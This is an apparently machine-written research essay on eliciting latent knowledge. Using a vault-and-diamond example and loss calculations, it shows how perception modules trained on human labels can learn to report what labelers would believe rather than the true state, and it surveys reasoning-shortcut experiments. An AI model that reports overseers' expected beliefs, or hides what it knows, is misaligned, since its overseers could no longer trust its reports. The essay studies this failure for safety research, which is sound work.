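# Perception modules trained on human labels: do they report the true state or what labelers would believe?

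## Background: reporters, human simulators and systems that separate perception from reasoning

Some AI systems make predictions with a neural network and a program that people can read. The neural network, or *perception module*, takes raw sensor data such as camera images and outputs values for a list of named variables, called *symbols*. One symbol might be "diamond in room", which is either true or false. The program, or *symbolic program*, then predicts outcomes from these values. It may consist of code, logical rules or a probabilistic model.

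Engineers rarely have the correct value of every symbol for every training image, because someone would have to write each value down. They can instead train the module indirectly, by adjusting it until the program's predictions match outcomes that people have labeled. But a *labeler*, a person who looks at part of the sensor record and states what happened, can be wrong. A module that matches the labels may therefore output either the true state of the world or what a labeler would believe, and these outputs are the same wherever labelers judge correctly.

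Alignment researchers call a system that outputs the labeler's belief a *human simulator*. The term comes from work on *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), the problem of training a model to report the information it represents internally, including facts that people cannot check.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, introduced the standard illustration of ELK, a vault with a diamond in it. An AI system operates the vault's locks and other machinery to keep thieves out. Its core is a *predictor*, a network that uses the camera's video so far and a candidate sequence of actions to predict the video the camera will record if the vault carries those actions out. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted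 video should get the best rating. Many action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the raters depend on the video.

A search for actions whose predicted video looks good can select actions that swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predicted video is still accurate, because the camera will show what looks like a diamond. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense "know" about the tampering, because the tampering is why the camera will keep showing a diamond. This is true by construction in the simplified models they analyse, but for a real network it is a plausible guess about what accurate prediction requires.

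They propose adding a *reporter*, a second output that branches off the same network, uses the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in human terms. Before the vault acts, someone could ask it whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. Christiano and colleagues consider only questions like this one, where a wrong answer is unambiguously wrong.

The obvious way to train a reporter is to ask it about simple scenes, where people are confident of what happened, and reward it for agreeing with them. The hope is that it will also answer correctly about scenes that people cannot judge. But at least two very different reporters would do well in this training.

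### Direct translators and human simulators

Christiano and colleagues make the difference precise by supposing that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a graph whose arrows show which variables depend on which. Such a net can be used to compute probabilities for unobserved variables from the observed ones. The person's net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what occupies it.

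The two nets differ in *ontology*, the set of concepts in which a person or a model represents the world. The *translation problem* is how to map a model's internal representation to the corresponding human concepts. This looks easy for points in space. Christiano and colleagues worry more about messy mismatches, in which the model's internal variables do not resemble anything a person would recognise as a concept, than about tidy ones, such as atoms versus solid objects.

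A *direct translator* is a reporter that solves the translation problem by finding the diamond among the predictor's points in space and setting the human variable to match. If the predictor infers that a robber will take the diamond, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, even if the video looks reassuring.

A human simulator takes only the video and the action sequence, infers what a person would conclude from them, and outputs that conclusion. It ignores most of what the predictor has computed. Its answers match the direct translator's as long as people judge correctly, but when the video misleads people, it outputs their mistaken conclusion.

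Christiano and colleagues describe two versions of the human simulator, and the difference matters when trying to fix the problem with better labels. The simpler version copies the labelers' inference, including its mistakes. If labelers tend to overlook a faint reflection on a screen, the simulator misses it too.

Labels from someone better informed than a human observer can expose a reporter that copies the observer's beliefs. Suppose a trusted operator tampers with the camera and then labels the recording. The camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. A reporter that copies this observer will answer that nothing is wrong, which contradicts the operator's label.

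The improved version of the human simulator survives this. It keeps the human concepts but reasons with them much better than any labeler, making the best inference it can from the same video and actions. It can check all hundred vulnerabilities, so it agrees with the operator as well. What it cannot do is report a fact that human concepts leave out. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that corrupts the vault's memory through some property of transistors, under conditions that look innocuous, on physical principles that no person understands. The predictor's net represents the attack, so a direct translator would report tampering. The best possible reasoner in human concepts would not. ("Best possible" has a limit: perfect inference in a large Bayes net is computationally out of reach, so the improved simulator is only as good as its computing budget.)

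None of this shows that training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a training method if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. They write that it is not obvious which reporter training would find if labelers make no mistakes. The human simulator gets a lower training loss when the labels contain errors.

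### Perception modules and symbolic programs

In the original vault the predictor reasons in whatever terms training gave it, and the reporter has to translate afterwards. The two-part design reverses the order. People choose the concepts first, and the program does its reasoning in those concepts:

sensors → perception module → symbols → symbolic program → predicted outcome

Systems that separate perception from reasoning are common in neuro-symbolic AI, the field that combines neural networks with explicit reasoning. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes their general form as a "concept extractor" that feeds an "inference layer", which applies rules supplied in advance.

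These systems are attractive because people can read their rules. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) lists opacity, the lack of guarantees and the difficulty of building in expert knowledge among the main faults of purely neural systems. A *world model* is any model that predicts how an environment changes, usually in response to actions. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), people can inspect, replay and verify a world model written as code separately from the language model that wrote it. When a forecast goes wrong, someone can find the faulty line and change it.

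An experiment by Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, illustrates the benefit of being able to edit a system's rules. Their system plans routes through a small game world with two rooms and a door between them. After training, they changed the game so that the door opened and closed at every time step, crushing anything in the doorway. They rewrote the program's rules to match and left the neural network unchanged. With its better planning method, the system solved 94.9% of the test cases, compared with 7.2% for a purely neural world model, which had no rules to rewrite. The comparison favors the two-part system because it was given a correct description of the new door, but the system was designed to allow such edits.

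Nobody can build the whole system from expert rules if the input is images. Belle and Marcus give the example of black-and-white pictures of 16 by 16 pixels. There are 2^256 possible pictures of this size, and no one can write rules to identify which of them contain a diamond. They conclude that systems built on expert rules need neural networks for the data-heavy work.

The readable program gets its symbol values from an unreadable network, so its predictions are only as good as those values. Marconato and colleagues warn that a symbol's name does not determine its *grounding*, the actual relation between the symbol and the world. A programmer who labels an output "diamond in room" knows what the words mean, but what the network's output means depends on its training. Researchers disagree about whether readable rules help against human simulators.

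### Where current systems get their symbols

Many recent world models that predict with programs avoid the perception problem because they work in simulated worlds where the true state is available. In *PoE-World*, by Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), a language model writes hundreds of small Python programs, each covering one regularity of an Atari game, such as what happens when the player touches a skull. The system weights the programs and multiplies their predictions together. The programs work on lists of objects with positions and velocities, which come from OCAtari, a software tool that parses game frames into objects. OCAtari was not reliable enough as released, so Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to patch it by hand for both of their games. They say the need for these patches made it infeasible to run their method on the full set of Atari games.

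*Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write one complete Python program per game, and reads the moving objects from the game's memory with the same tool. Some of the fixed scenery, such as walls, can come from screenshots. *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) infers probabilistic programs for simple video games from play and written advice. Its learner also receives its experience in symbolic form, but a real vault has no game memory from which to read objects directly.

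*VisualPatchWorld*, by Bai and Xiong (2026), measures how much planning success drops when symbols come from images instead of the simulator's state. The system fits a Python program to recorded motion in four simulated control tasks and then uses the program to plan. Planning succeeded in 69.0% of trials on average with symbols taken directly from the simulator, and in 61.0% with symbols from an image-processing tool. The whole drop came from two tasks. Success fell from 72% to 60% in a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, and from 86% to 66% in a cube-handling task. These are single runs of fifty trials per task, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The image tool was hand-engineered for each environment, which again suggests that this alternative to a learned front end scales poorly. Bai and Xiong also tried a general vision-language model, a network trained on images and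 text together, which recognised what was in the scene but did not give reliable coordinates.

Coordinates matter less when the symbols are plain facts about a scene. RoVLaP, the robot planner in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026), uses a vision-language model to assign a probability to each named fact. It combines these into a probability for each possible state, sets the probability of logically impossible states to zero, and plans using the resulting probabilities.

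The system of Andreoni and colleagues is the closest match to the design at issue because its program takes part in training the perception module. A neural encoder turns each game image into degrees of truth between 0 and 1 for concepts such as "agent in this cell" or "lava in that cell". Hand-written rules in temporal logic, a logic with operators like "eventually" and "always", predict the next state from the current one. The rules have no adjustable parameters, but they are differentiable, so errors in the program's output can be used to correct the encoder. Each training run of the game has a few yes-or-no labels, such as whether the agent eventually reached the goal, but nobody labels the individual concepts.

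Andreoni and colleagues tried two versions of the logic. The encoder learned to identify the concepts almost perfectly with one version but failed with the other at every training set size. The success depended on conditions that a vault with a thief would not meet. The labels follow from the simulator's true state, so no labeler can be fooled, and the paper assumes that a single image fully reveals every concept.

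### The vault with two parts

Now take those conditions away. A vault holds a diamond on a pedestal. A camera points at the pedestal, and a sensor inside the pedestal measures the weight on it. Labelers watch the camera video and never see the weight readings. A thief may take the diamond, and may first put a screen in front of the camera with a picture of the diamond on it. (Christiano and colleagues have a robber with a similar screen, which rips after he has left.)

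The perception module receives the video and the weight readings and outputs two symbols, "diamond in room" and "camera blocked". In its simplest form, the program has two rules. It predicts "safe" if "diamond in room" is true and "stolen" if it is false, and it calls a guard if "camera blocked" is true. Labelers state only whether the diamond is safe or stolen.

Five letters cover the parts of the example:

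- *s* is the true state: whether the diamond is there, and whether a screen is up.
- *x* is the full sensor record, video and weight together.
- *o* is the part of *x* that labelers see, here the video.
- *z* is the set of symbol values that the perception module computes from *x*.
- *l* is the label, which a labeler gives after looking at *o*.

There is no separate predictor in this version, so the perception module also takes over the reporter's role. It acts as a direct translator if *z* gives its best estimate of *s* from everything in *x*. It acts as a human simulator if *z* gives what a person would conclude from *o*. Four nights at the vault show where these come apart:

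| What happens (*s*) | Weight on pedestal | Video (*o*) | Label (*l*) | "Diamond in room": direct translator | "Diamond in room": human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | Normal | Diamond | Safe | True | True |
| Theft in plain view | Zero | Empty pedestal | Stolen | False | False |
| Theft behind a clumsy screen | Zero | Diamond, with a faint edge that the labeler misses | Safe | False | True if it copies labelers, false if it makes the best inference |
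| Theft behind a perfect screen | Zero | Diamond | Safe | False | True in both versions |

A perception module that acts as a human simulator can report "diamond in room: true" after the diamond is gone, if the labeler would believe it is still there. The program then predicts "safe", and the labeler agrees. Auditing the program's rules won't reveal the problem, because the program applies them correctly to a false input. If the module sets "camera blocked" by the same method, the program won't call the guard either.

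The weight sensor makes this case easier than the transistor attack in one respect. Labelers would immediately understand a reading of zero if they saw it, so their concepts are adequate and they only lack access to part of *x*. If the vault's sensors picked up traces that no person could interpret, there would also be the translation problem. A thief could defeat both sensors by leaving a stone of the diamond's weight on the pedestal. Then *x* would hold no trace of the theft, and no training method could make the module report it.

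## What the training loss rewards when people supply the labels

A truthful perception module and a human simulator give different outputs only when a screen hides a theft. Training adjusts the module only to reduce the *loss*, a number that measures how badly the whole system predicts the labels. Which module gets the lower loss depends on how people produced the labels, and the vault is simple enough to work this out exactly.

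### The loss and its two parts

A perception module usually outputs q(z | x), the probability it gives to the symbol values *z* when the sensor record is *x*. The program supplies P(l | z), the probability of label *l* given those values. If the vault's program assumes that labelers make a mistake on 1% of nights, it gives the label "safe" a probability of 0.99 when "diamond in room" is true and 0.01 when it is false.

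To predict a label, the system goes through every possible set of symbol values, multiplies the two probabilities and adds up the results. Call this prediction m(l | x):

m(l | x) = Σ_z q(z | x) · P(l | z)

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the label the labeler actually chose, averaged over the training nights:

Loss = −E[ log Σ_z q(z | x) · P(l | z) ]

With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in *nats*. The loss is 0.01 nats when the model gives the actual label a probability of 0.99, and 4.6 nats when it gives that label a probability of 0.01. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula of the same form for DeepProbLog, a system that connects a neural network to a logic program.

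Now write r(l | x) for the frequency with which labelers actually give label *l* on nights with record *x*. For one such record, the expected loss is −Σ_l r(l | x) log m(l | x). Adding and subtracting Σ_l r(l | x) log r(l | x), then averaging over records, splits the loss in two:

Loss = E[ −Σ_l r(l | x) log r(l | x) ] + E[ Σ_l r(l | x) log( r(l | x) / m(l | x) ) ]

The first term is the *entropy* of the labels, which measures how unpredictable they remain given the full sensor record. The second is a *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far the module's predictions are from the actual label frequencies. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two match. Because no module can change the entropy, training can lower the loss only by reducing the divergence.

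The true state *s* appears in neither term. It influences the loss only through its effects on the sensor record and the labels. The target doesn't depend on the weight reading either, because a labeler who sees only the video *o* cannot respond to the weight, so r(l | x) equals r(l | o). Two nights with identical videos therefore have identical label frequencies. The loss is lowest if the system makes the same prediction for both, even if the diamond is on the pedestal one night and in a thief's bag the next. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses such a pair to distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator.

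Labels can also fail to reflect sensor readings that people have access to. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that streams its camera images and every point its laser scanner measures to a person. The person cannot interpret the points, so the drone's AI may have a much more accurate picture of what is in front of the drone. A reading that labelers cannot interpret has the same effect on the labels, and therefore on the training loss, as one they never see.

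The true state does appear in a related result by Marconato and colleagues, who also bound a system's performance by a divergence and an entropy. They assume that hidden true concepts generate both the image and the label, and that no example ever violates the program's rules. This suits their standard task, in which the input is two pictures of digits and the label is their sum. In the vault, the true state reaches the label only through a video and a person's judgment. A hidden theft with the label "safe" is exactly the kind of example that their assumption rules out. (Correct labels do not guarantee correct symbols either: *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) treats finding the right labels and finding the true concepts as separate questions.)

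### When the labels are always right

Suppose every theft in the training data happens in plain view and labelers never make a mistake. The truthful module and the human simulator then give the same outputs, and both have a loss of 0.010 nats per night. No module can do better with this program, because the program never gives any label a probability above 0.99.

*ELK Proposal*, an attempt to design a better reporter, explains that the human simulator does so well because it reproduces the process that generated the labels. The truthful module does equally well because the labels happen to be true.

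Friedl and colleagues describe an engineer who labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect. Every label in the training set is right. A model trained on these labels could learn to predict whether code is correct or which label the engineer would give it. Both policies are optimal in training, but they differ on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

Friedl and colleagues turn this into a theorem about any evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions. If a training method is indifferent between all agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that outputs the evaluator's beliefs. They call this agent an *evaluation simulator*, because the evaluator need not be a person. The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it shows that training can produce such an agent but doesn't estimate how likely this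 is. It also applies only to indifferent methods, and real training methods usually find some solutions more easily than others.

The main question is therefore which module is easier to learn. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that it may be simpler for a reporter to work out answers itself than to translate them from a large predictor that uses unfamiliar concepts. *ELK Proposal* similarly argues that translation probably gets harder as the predictor becomes more sophisticated, while the difficulty of simulating a person stays fixed. If so, a tie in training loss becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable.

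In the small vault, training might well favor a module that reports the true state instead. On every correctly labeled night, the weight reading alone is enough to determine the label. A normal weight means "safe" and zero means "stolen". Reading one number is much easier than recognising a diamond on video. A module that learned to rely on the scale would also report thefts hidden behind a screen, although no label rewarded it for that. But this depends on a sensor that tracks the diamond this directly, and on training data in which no hidden theft is labeled "safe".

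### When a screen fools the labelers

Suppose that on 20 of 1,000 nights, a thief takes the diamond behind a perfect screen. The labelers see a diamond on the video and write "safe" for those nights. They label the other 980 nights correctly.

The human simulator outputs "diamond in room: true" on all 20 nights with a hidden theft. The program gives a probability of 0.99 to "safe", which is the label, so the loss is −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01005 nats per night. The truthful module outputs "false" on those nights, so the program gives "safe" a probability of 0.01 and the loss is −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.605 nats per night.

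Truthful module: (980 × 0.01005 + 20 × 4.605) / 1,000 ≈ 0.102 nats per night

Human simulator: (1,000 × 0.01005) / 1,000 ≈ 0.010 nats per night

The truthful module's loss is ten times as high, and about nine tenths of it comes from the 20 nights on which the module is right and the labelers are wrong. Training will push the module to change its output on those nights. Even giving the diamond a 50% chance of being there would reduce the system's loss on each of those nights from 4.6 nats to 0.69.

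The averages understate the gap. Each hidden theft makes the labels 99 times as probable under the human simulator as under the truthful module. Over 20 nights the factor is 99^20, or about 10^40. In a Bayesian comparison, the prior would have to favor the truthful module by that factor to cancel out the evidence from the labels.

These mistakes do so much harm because a module can predict them from the sensor record. Suppose instead that the labelers understand every night correctly but make 20 typing errors, scattered at random over the 1,000 nights. The truthful module again loses 0.102 nats per night. Hedging slightly on every night would lower this to 0.098, but no module can do better without memorising individual nights, because nothing in the record shows where the typing errors are. In the two-part formula, 0.098 of the 0.102 nats is now entropy, which training cannot reduce. With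 the hidden thefts, the entropy is zero and the whole 0.102 is divergence. Both cases have 20 wrong labels, but training favours the human simulator only when the errors come from hidden thefts.

Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They call an agent "robustly capable" if it acts optimally for its training objective however conditions change. If the evaluator makes *learnable* mistakes during training, meaning mistakes with a pattern the agent can pick up, then every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. Real networks fall short of this standard, so a few learnable mistakes do not guarantee that training will produce a human simulator, but getting closer to the optimum brings the system closer to being one.

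Raising the program's assumed rate of label errors barely helps the truthful module. At 2% of nights, the true rate here, the truthful module's loss falls only to 0.098 nats, while the human simulator's rises to 0.020. A single error rate treats every night as equally likely to have a wrong label, but all the wrong labels fall on nights with a screen. A program with a rule for how screens mislead labelers could predict "safe" from a truthful report of the theft and the screen. The simple program has no such rule, so it can predict the wrong label only if the module outputs a false symbol.

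The loss also depends on why the labelers are wrong. If they overlook the faint edge of a clumsy screen, the improved human simulator still detects it, outputs "false" and incurs the same loss of 4.6 nats as the truthful module. The cruder simulator copies the labelers' mistake, so careless labeling favors it.

### When the labels come from better evidence

Removing the 20 hidden thefts from the training data would restore the tie, because both modules have a loss of 0.010 nats per night on the remaining 980. But someone would have to find those 20 nights first, and the labelers can't do it from the video because nothing in it looks doubtful.

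Anyone who can find the thefts can also label them. Suppose an inspector walks into the vault each morning, looks behind the screen and corrects the label to "stolen". Now the truthful module matches all 1,000 labels. The human simulator still outputs "true" on the 20 nights with a hidden theft, so the losses change places:

| Training data | Truthful module (nats per night) | Human simulator (nats per night) |
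|---|---|---|
| 1,000 nights, hidden thefts labeled "safe" | 0.102 | 0.010 |
| 980 nights, hidden thefts removed | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 nights, hidden thefts labeled "stolen" after inspection | 0.010 | 0.102 |

The inspector's labels depend on something the video does not show, so r(l | x) no longer equals r(l | o). The weight reading now helps predict the label, so training rewards the module for using it.

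This advantage holds only over a module that simulates a person watching the video. A module that outputs what the *inspector* would believe also matches every label. If a thief leaves a glass copy that the inspector mistakes for the diamond, the label is again "safe", and the training loss penalizes a module that reports the theft.

The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* objects to a similar plan, which is to install extra sensors, leave them out of what the AI has to predict, and show people their readings before they answer questions. A better human simulator could predict those readings too and output what a person would conclude from the complete set. This need not take much more computation than the original simulation. The Alignment Research Center claims only that such failures are possible. Better evidence still reduces the number of nights on which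 belief and truth differ, and so the number on which training can favor the wrong module.

### When the labels arrive later

So far the labels have described the same moment as the symbols. A program that predicts outcomes can also be trained on labels that people give later, which changes what the module must output.

Say the module processes the sensor record at midnight, and labelers look at the video at eight the next morning. The program assumes that nobody will enter the vault in between, so it predicts the label "safe" if the diamond is in the room at midnight. Suppose a thief takes the diamond at eleven, before the module runs, and hangs a screen in front of the camera. The screen rips at three, so in the morning the labelers see an empty pedestal and write "stolen".

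At midnight the video still shows a diamond. If the module outputs what a person would believe at midnight, the program predicts "safe" and the system incurs a loss of 4.6 nats. To predict the morning label correctly, the program must start from "diamond in room: false". A later label can therefore reward the module for reporting a theft that nobody can see yet.

This works only for thefts that come to light before the labelers look. Suppose that 15 of the 20 screens rip overnight and 5 hold. Suppose also that the sensor record shows at midnight which ones will hold, perhaps because the weak screens are already sagging. Three modules now compete:

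| What the module outputs at midnight | Nights that contradict the morning label | Loss (nats per night) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the diamond is there | 5 | 0.033 |
| What a person would believe at midnight | 15 | 0.079 |
| What labelers will believe in the morning | 0 | 0.010 |

The truthful module gets a lower training loss than the module that simulates what labelers believe at midnight, but a module that predicts what they will believe in the morning gets a lower loss than both. When there is a theft, this third module reports it if the screen will predictably rip and conceals it if the screen will hold.

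If the module can detect a theft but cannot tell which screens will hold, it gets the lowest loss by giving theft a probability of about 76% on each of the 20 nights, even though the weight reading makes theft practically certain on all of them. Its output would be named "diamond in room" but would track the chance that labelers find out about a theft.

Waiting longer before collecting labels lets people discover more thefts. Adding outcomes that do not depend on anyone's opinion may help more. If the program also had to predict the next weight reading, a false "diamond in room: true" would lead it to predict a normal weight, but the scale would show zero a moment later. *ELK contest submission route understanding through the human* proposes a related design that forces the predictor to rely on the reporter's answers, so that uninformative answers make its predictions worse. But a human simulator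 would make worse predictions only in training situations where a person's beliefs are not enough to predict the sensor readings.

### Knowledge withheld and knowledge never learned

A module that outputs "diamond in room: true" when the pedestal is empty may compute internally that the diamond is gone and still output "true". Or it may never have learned to work out where the diamond is, because no label rewarded it for doing so. In both cases, the program receives the same false symbol and does not send for the guard.

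Christiano and colleagues count an answer as an ELK failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows that it is wrong. They think the last condition is most likely to hold when a model correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event but its answer denies that the event happened. A module that ignores the scale does not meet this condition because it has learned too little to have any latent knowledge to elicit.

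Friedl and colleagues draw a related distinction between *truthful* answers, which match the true state, and *honest* answers, which give the value the system considers most probable given what it observes. A module that never learned to use the scale can be honest and still wrong. A module that works out that the diamond was stolen but reports that it is there is dishonest in their sense, whatever the cause. They prove that honest and truthful answers coincide for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information. Their proofs assume that the agent and its developers share a set of variables, so they do not address the translation problem.

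A module that learns everything from labels is especially likely to miss the truth altogether. If labelers judge every night by the video, a module that can already predict their judgment from the video gains nothing from the weight reading. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* makes this point about question-answering systems in general. A system trained only on questions that people can answer never had to learn to answer harder ones, so it will fail at them even if it is trying to be correct. The essay makes an exception for questions whose answers people could not have worked out but observed afterwards, which may teach the system more. Labels from the inspector or from a ripped screen are of this kind. The scale in the vault is also a partial exception, since a module could learn what the scale's readings mean from ordinary nights.

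The essay's argument also explains why the original ELK setup includes a predictor. Sensor readings are not limited by human judgment, so learning to predict them can teach a network things that no labeler could. Developers can do the same with a perception module by *pretraining* it, which here means training it to predict sensor readings before using any labels. They then add the symbol outputs and train the whole system on labels.

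How much the module learns about the diamond depends on what it has to predict. On a night with a perfect screen, the weight reading is zero at midnight and zero a minute later. A network can predict the second zero by copying the first, without representing a diamond. Predicting what the camera will show when the screen comes down is harder. The recent video shows a diamond and the next frame will show an empty pedestal, so the network has to combine the weight reading with the video, somewhat as a detective would. A network that learns to predict this probably represents the theft internally.

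Training on the labels can then leave that representation in place while the symbol output follows the labelers' beliefs. Pretraining therefore makes it more likely that the module represents the true state without reporting it, which is an ELK failure in the strict sense. Such a module is still better than one that never learned the true state, because methods that probe its hidden layers could find the information, and a different set of labels could teach the output to use it.

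Pretraining can also make the human simulator easier to learn. A network that predicts recordings of people has to model what they believe and how they will react, and the symbol output could use that model instead of the network's representation of the diamond. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* mentions that information about what people think may be easier to translate than the full state of the world. Christiano and colleagues think a reporter will almost inevitably reuse the predictor's model of people if the two are trained together. They focus on a reporter that learns to simulate people by itself, because it may be simpler than a direct translator even without an existing model to reuse.

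## How a correct program can rest on wrongly grounded symbols

The losses in the vault example were calculated for an imagined system, but researchers have measured a closely related failure, the *reasoning shortcut*, in systems they trained. A reasoning shortcut is a wrong grounding of the symbols that still lets the program predict every training label correctly. The rules and labels are correct, but the symbols don't track the things they are named after.

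In 2023, Marconato and colleagues illustrated this with a self-driving car. Its program has one symbol for red lights and another for pedestrians, and it stops the car if either is true. A perception module that reports every pedestrian as a red light still makes the car stop whenever it should, so the car's actions always match the labels. Now suppose the same module is installed in an ambulance whose program allows it to run red lights in an emergency. If a pedestrian steps into the road during an emergency, the module reports a red light and the ambulance doesn't stop.

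### Counting the wrong groundings

The definition that Marconato and colleagues give has two conditions. A module is a reasoning shortcut if no module of its kind has a lower training loss and its symbol values nevertheless fail to match the true ones:

Loss(q) = min Loss(q′), and q(z | x) ≠ p*(s | x) for some record x

Here p*(s | x) is the actual distribution of the true state given the sensor record. The condition on the loss separates shortcuts from ordinary mistakes, which more data or better training can fix.

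To count the shortcuts, they assume that the sensor record settles the true symbol values and that these values settle the label. A module that gives definite answers then amounts to a map α, which turns the true values *s* into reported values α(s). If β(z) is the label that the program derives from symbol values *z*, a map survives training exactly when

β(α(s)) = β(s) for every *s* that occurs in the training data

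The correct map, which leaves every value as it is, always survives. Every other survivor is a shortcut.

The car example shows how quickly shortcuts add up. "Red light" and "pedestrian" can each be true or false, so there are four combinations. Three mean "stop" and one means "go". A map can send each "stop" combination to any of the three without changing a label, but must leave the "go" combination where it is, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps. One of these is correct, and the other 26 are shortcuts that fit a training set covering all four combinations with no labeling errors. In their 2025 overview, Marconato and colleagues give the general rule that each label produced by M different combinations multiplies the number of maps by M^M.

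The count depends on the program's rules, the combinations that occur in the data, the training loss and the range of maps the network can represent. Every remedy researchers have tried changes at least one of these.

### Eight readings of four digits

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. Suppose a module must name images of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, giving each image a different name. The only labels it gets are two sums. The images of 0 and 3 add up to 3, and so do the images of 1 and 2.

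It can read the image of 0 as any of the four digits, and the image of 3 must then make up the difference. Two digits remain for the other pair, in either order, so there are 4 × 2 = 8 possible readings:

| Image of 0 | Image of 1 | Image of 2 | Image of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
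| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

All eight readings get both sums right. Only the top row names every digit correctly, and five rows get every digit wrong. If the module could use the same name twice, there would be 16 readings.

Two direct labels are enough to remove the ambiguity in this example. If someone labels the image of 1, the sum determines which image shows a 2, and only two readings remain. Labeling the image of 0 then leaves only one.

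Takemura and colleagues trace shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, meaning changes to the symbols that leave every rule satisfied. Such a change can involve more than two symbols. In another of their examples, three images must follow each other in a cycle where 0 comes after 2. Moving all three digits one step along the cycle breaks no rule, even though exchanging any two of them does. Checking a program for interchangeable pairs, like "red light" and "pedestrian", will therefore miss some shortcuts.

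Takemura and colleagues wrote a program that searches directly for wrong mappings and ran it on eight benchmark tasks. For a driving task with 21 symbols, it found 10,000 wrong mappings, its limit, in about half a second. A repair procedure that fixes one symbol at a time had to fix all 21 before no wrong mappings remained, which amounts to writing out the whole correct mapping by hand. They represented the driving task with only a handful of made-up examples, and a full training set would probably rule out many of these mappings.

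### Label accuracy and symbol accuracy

A count shows which shortcuts are possible, but a network might still learn the right symbols. Marconato and colleagues tested whether networks do learn them, using three methods: DeepProbLog, the semantic loss (which penalizes a network for outputs that break the rules) and logic tensor networks (which turn the rules into degrees of truth).

Their first experiments used training data with every combination of symbol values. For each method, they kept training models until 30 of them predicted the labels almost perfectly. On the task of adding two handwritten digits, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of those with the semantic loss and all of the logic tensor networks had learned a shortcut. A network that processes both images together can, for example, output the digits in the wrong order without changing the sum. No model learned a shortcut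 when the network had to process each digit separately.

Reading digits separately was not enough when the data had gaps. In a second task, the models trained on only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The even and odd digits could then trade places without spoiling any of the training sums. Marconato and colleagues scored the results with F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and runs from 0 to 100. Trained on the sums alone, the three methods scored 85.1, 99.3 and 98.1 on the labels. On the digits themselves they scored almost zero:

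| Training | DeepProbLog, digit F1 | Semantic loss, digit F1 | Logic tensor networks, digit F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| With reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| With an entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| With digit labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| With digit labels and an entropy term | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| With all three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Reconstruction requires a second network to redraw the image from the module's outputs. This stops the module from giving two different digits the same name, but consistently swapping two names loses no information, so the second network can learn the swapped names. The entropy term rewards the module for using all the digit names about equally often. Digit labels did little alone but helped a great deal when combined with the entropy term.

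Training on two tasks at once worked better. With three pairs of digits and only their sums as labels, all three methods scored 0.0 on the digits. With both sums and products, they scored 99.8, 99.8 and 98.3. The choice of tasks and examples matters, though. If the training pairs are 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, exchanging 4 and 5 changes neither their sum nor their product, although Marconato and colleagues write in their overview that sums and products together leave only the correct reading of these pairs. The pairs have to share digits to rule out the exchange.

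The driving experiment used frames from real dashcam video. The program derives four possible actions, such as "stop" and "turn left", from 21 symbols. Marconato and colleagues ran it with DeepProbLog, the only one of the three methods that guarantees that the output obeys the rules:

| Training | Action F1 | Symbol F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With an entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
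| With symbol labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With symbol labels and an entropy term | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Symbol labels raised the symbol score by 21 points and lowered the action score by 3. Anyone who picked the module that best predicts actions would therefore get worse symbols.

The symbol labels also had systematic errors. In many of the scenes where the car could turn left, the annotators had marked the symbols needed for that action as false, and every version of the module learned to report them as false. This is the closest that these experiments come to a human simulator.

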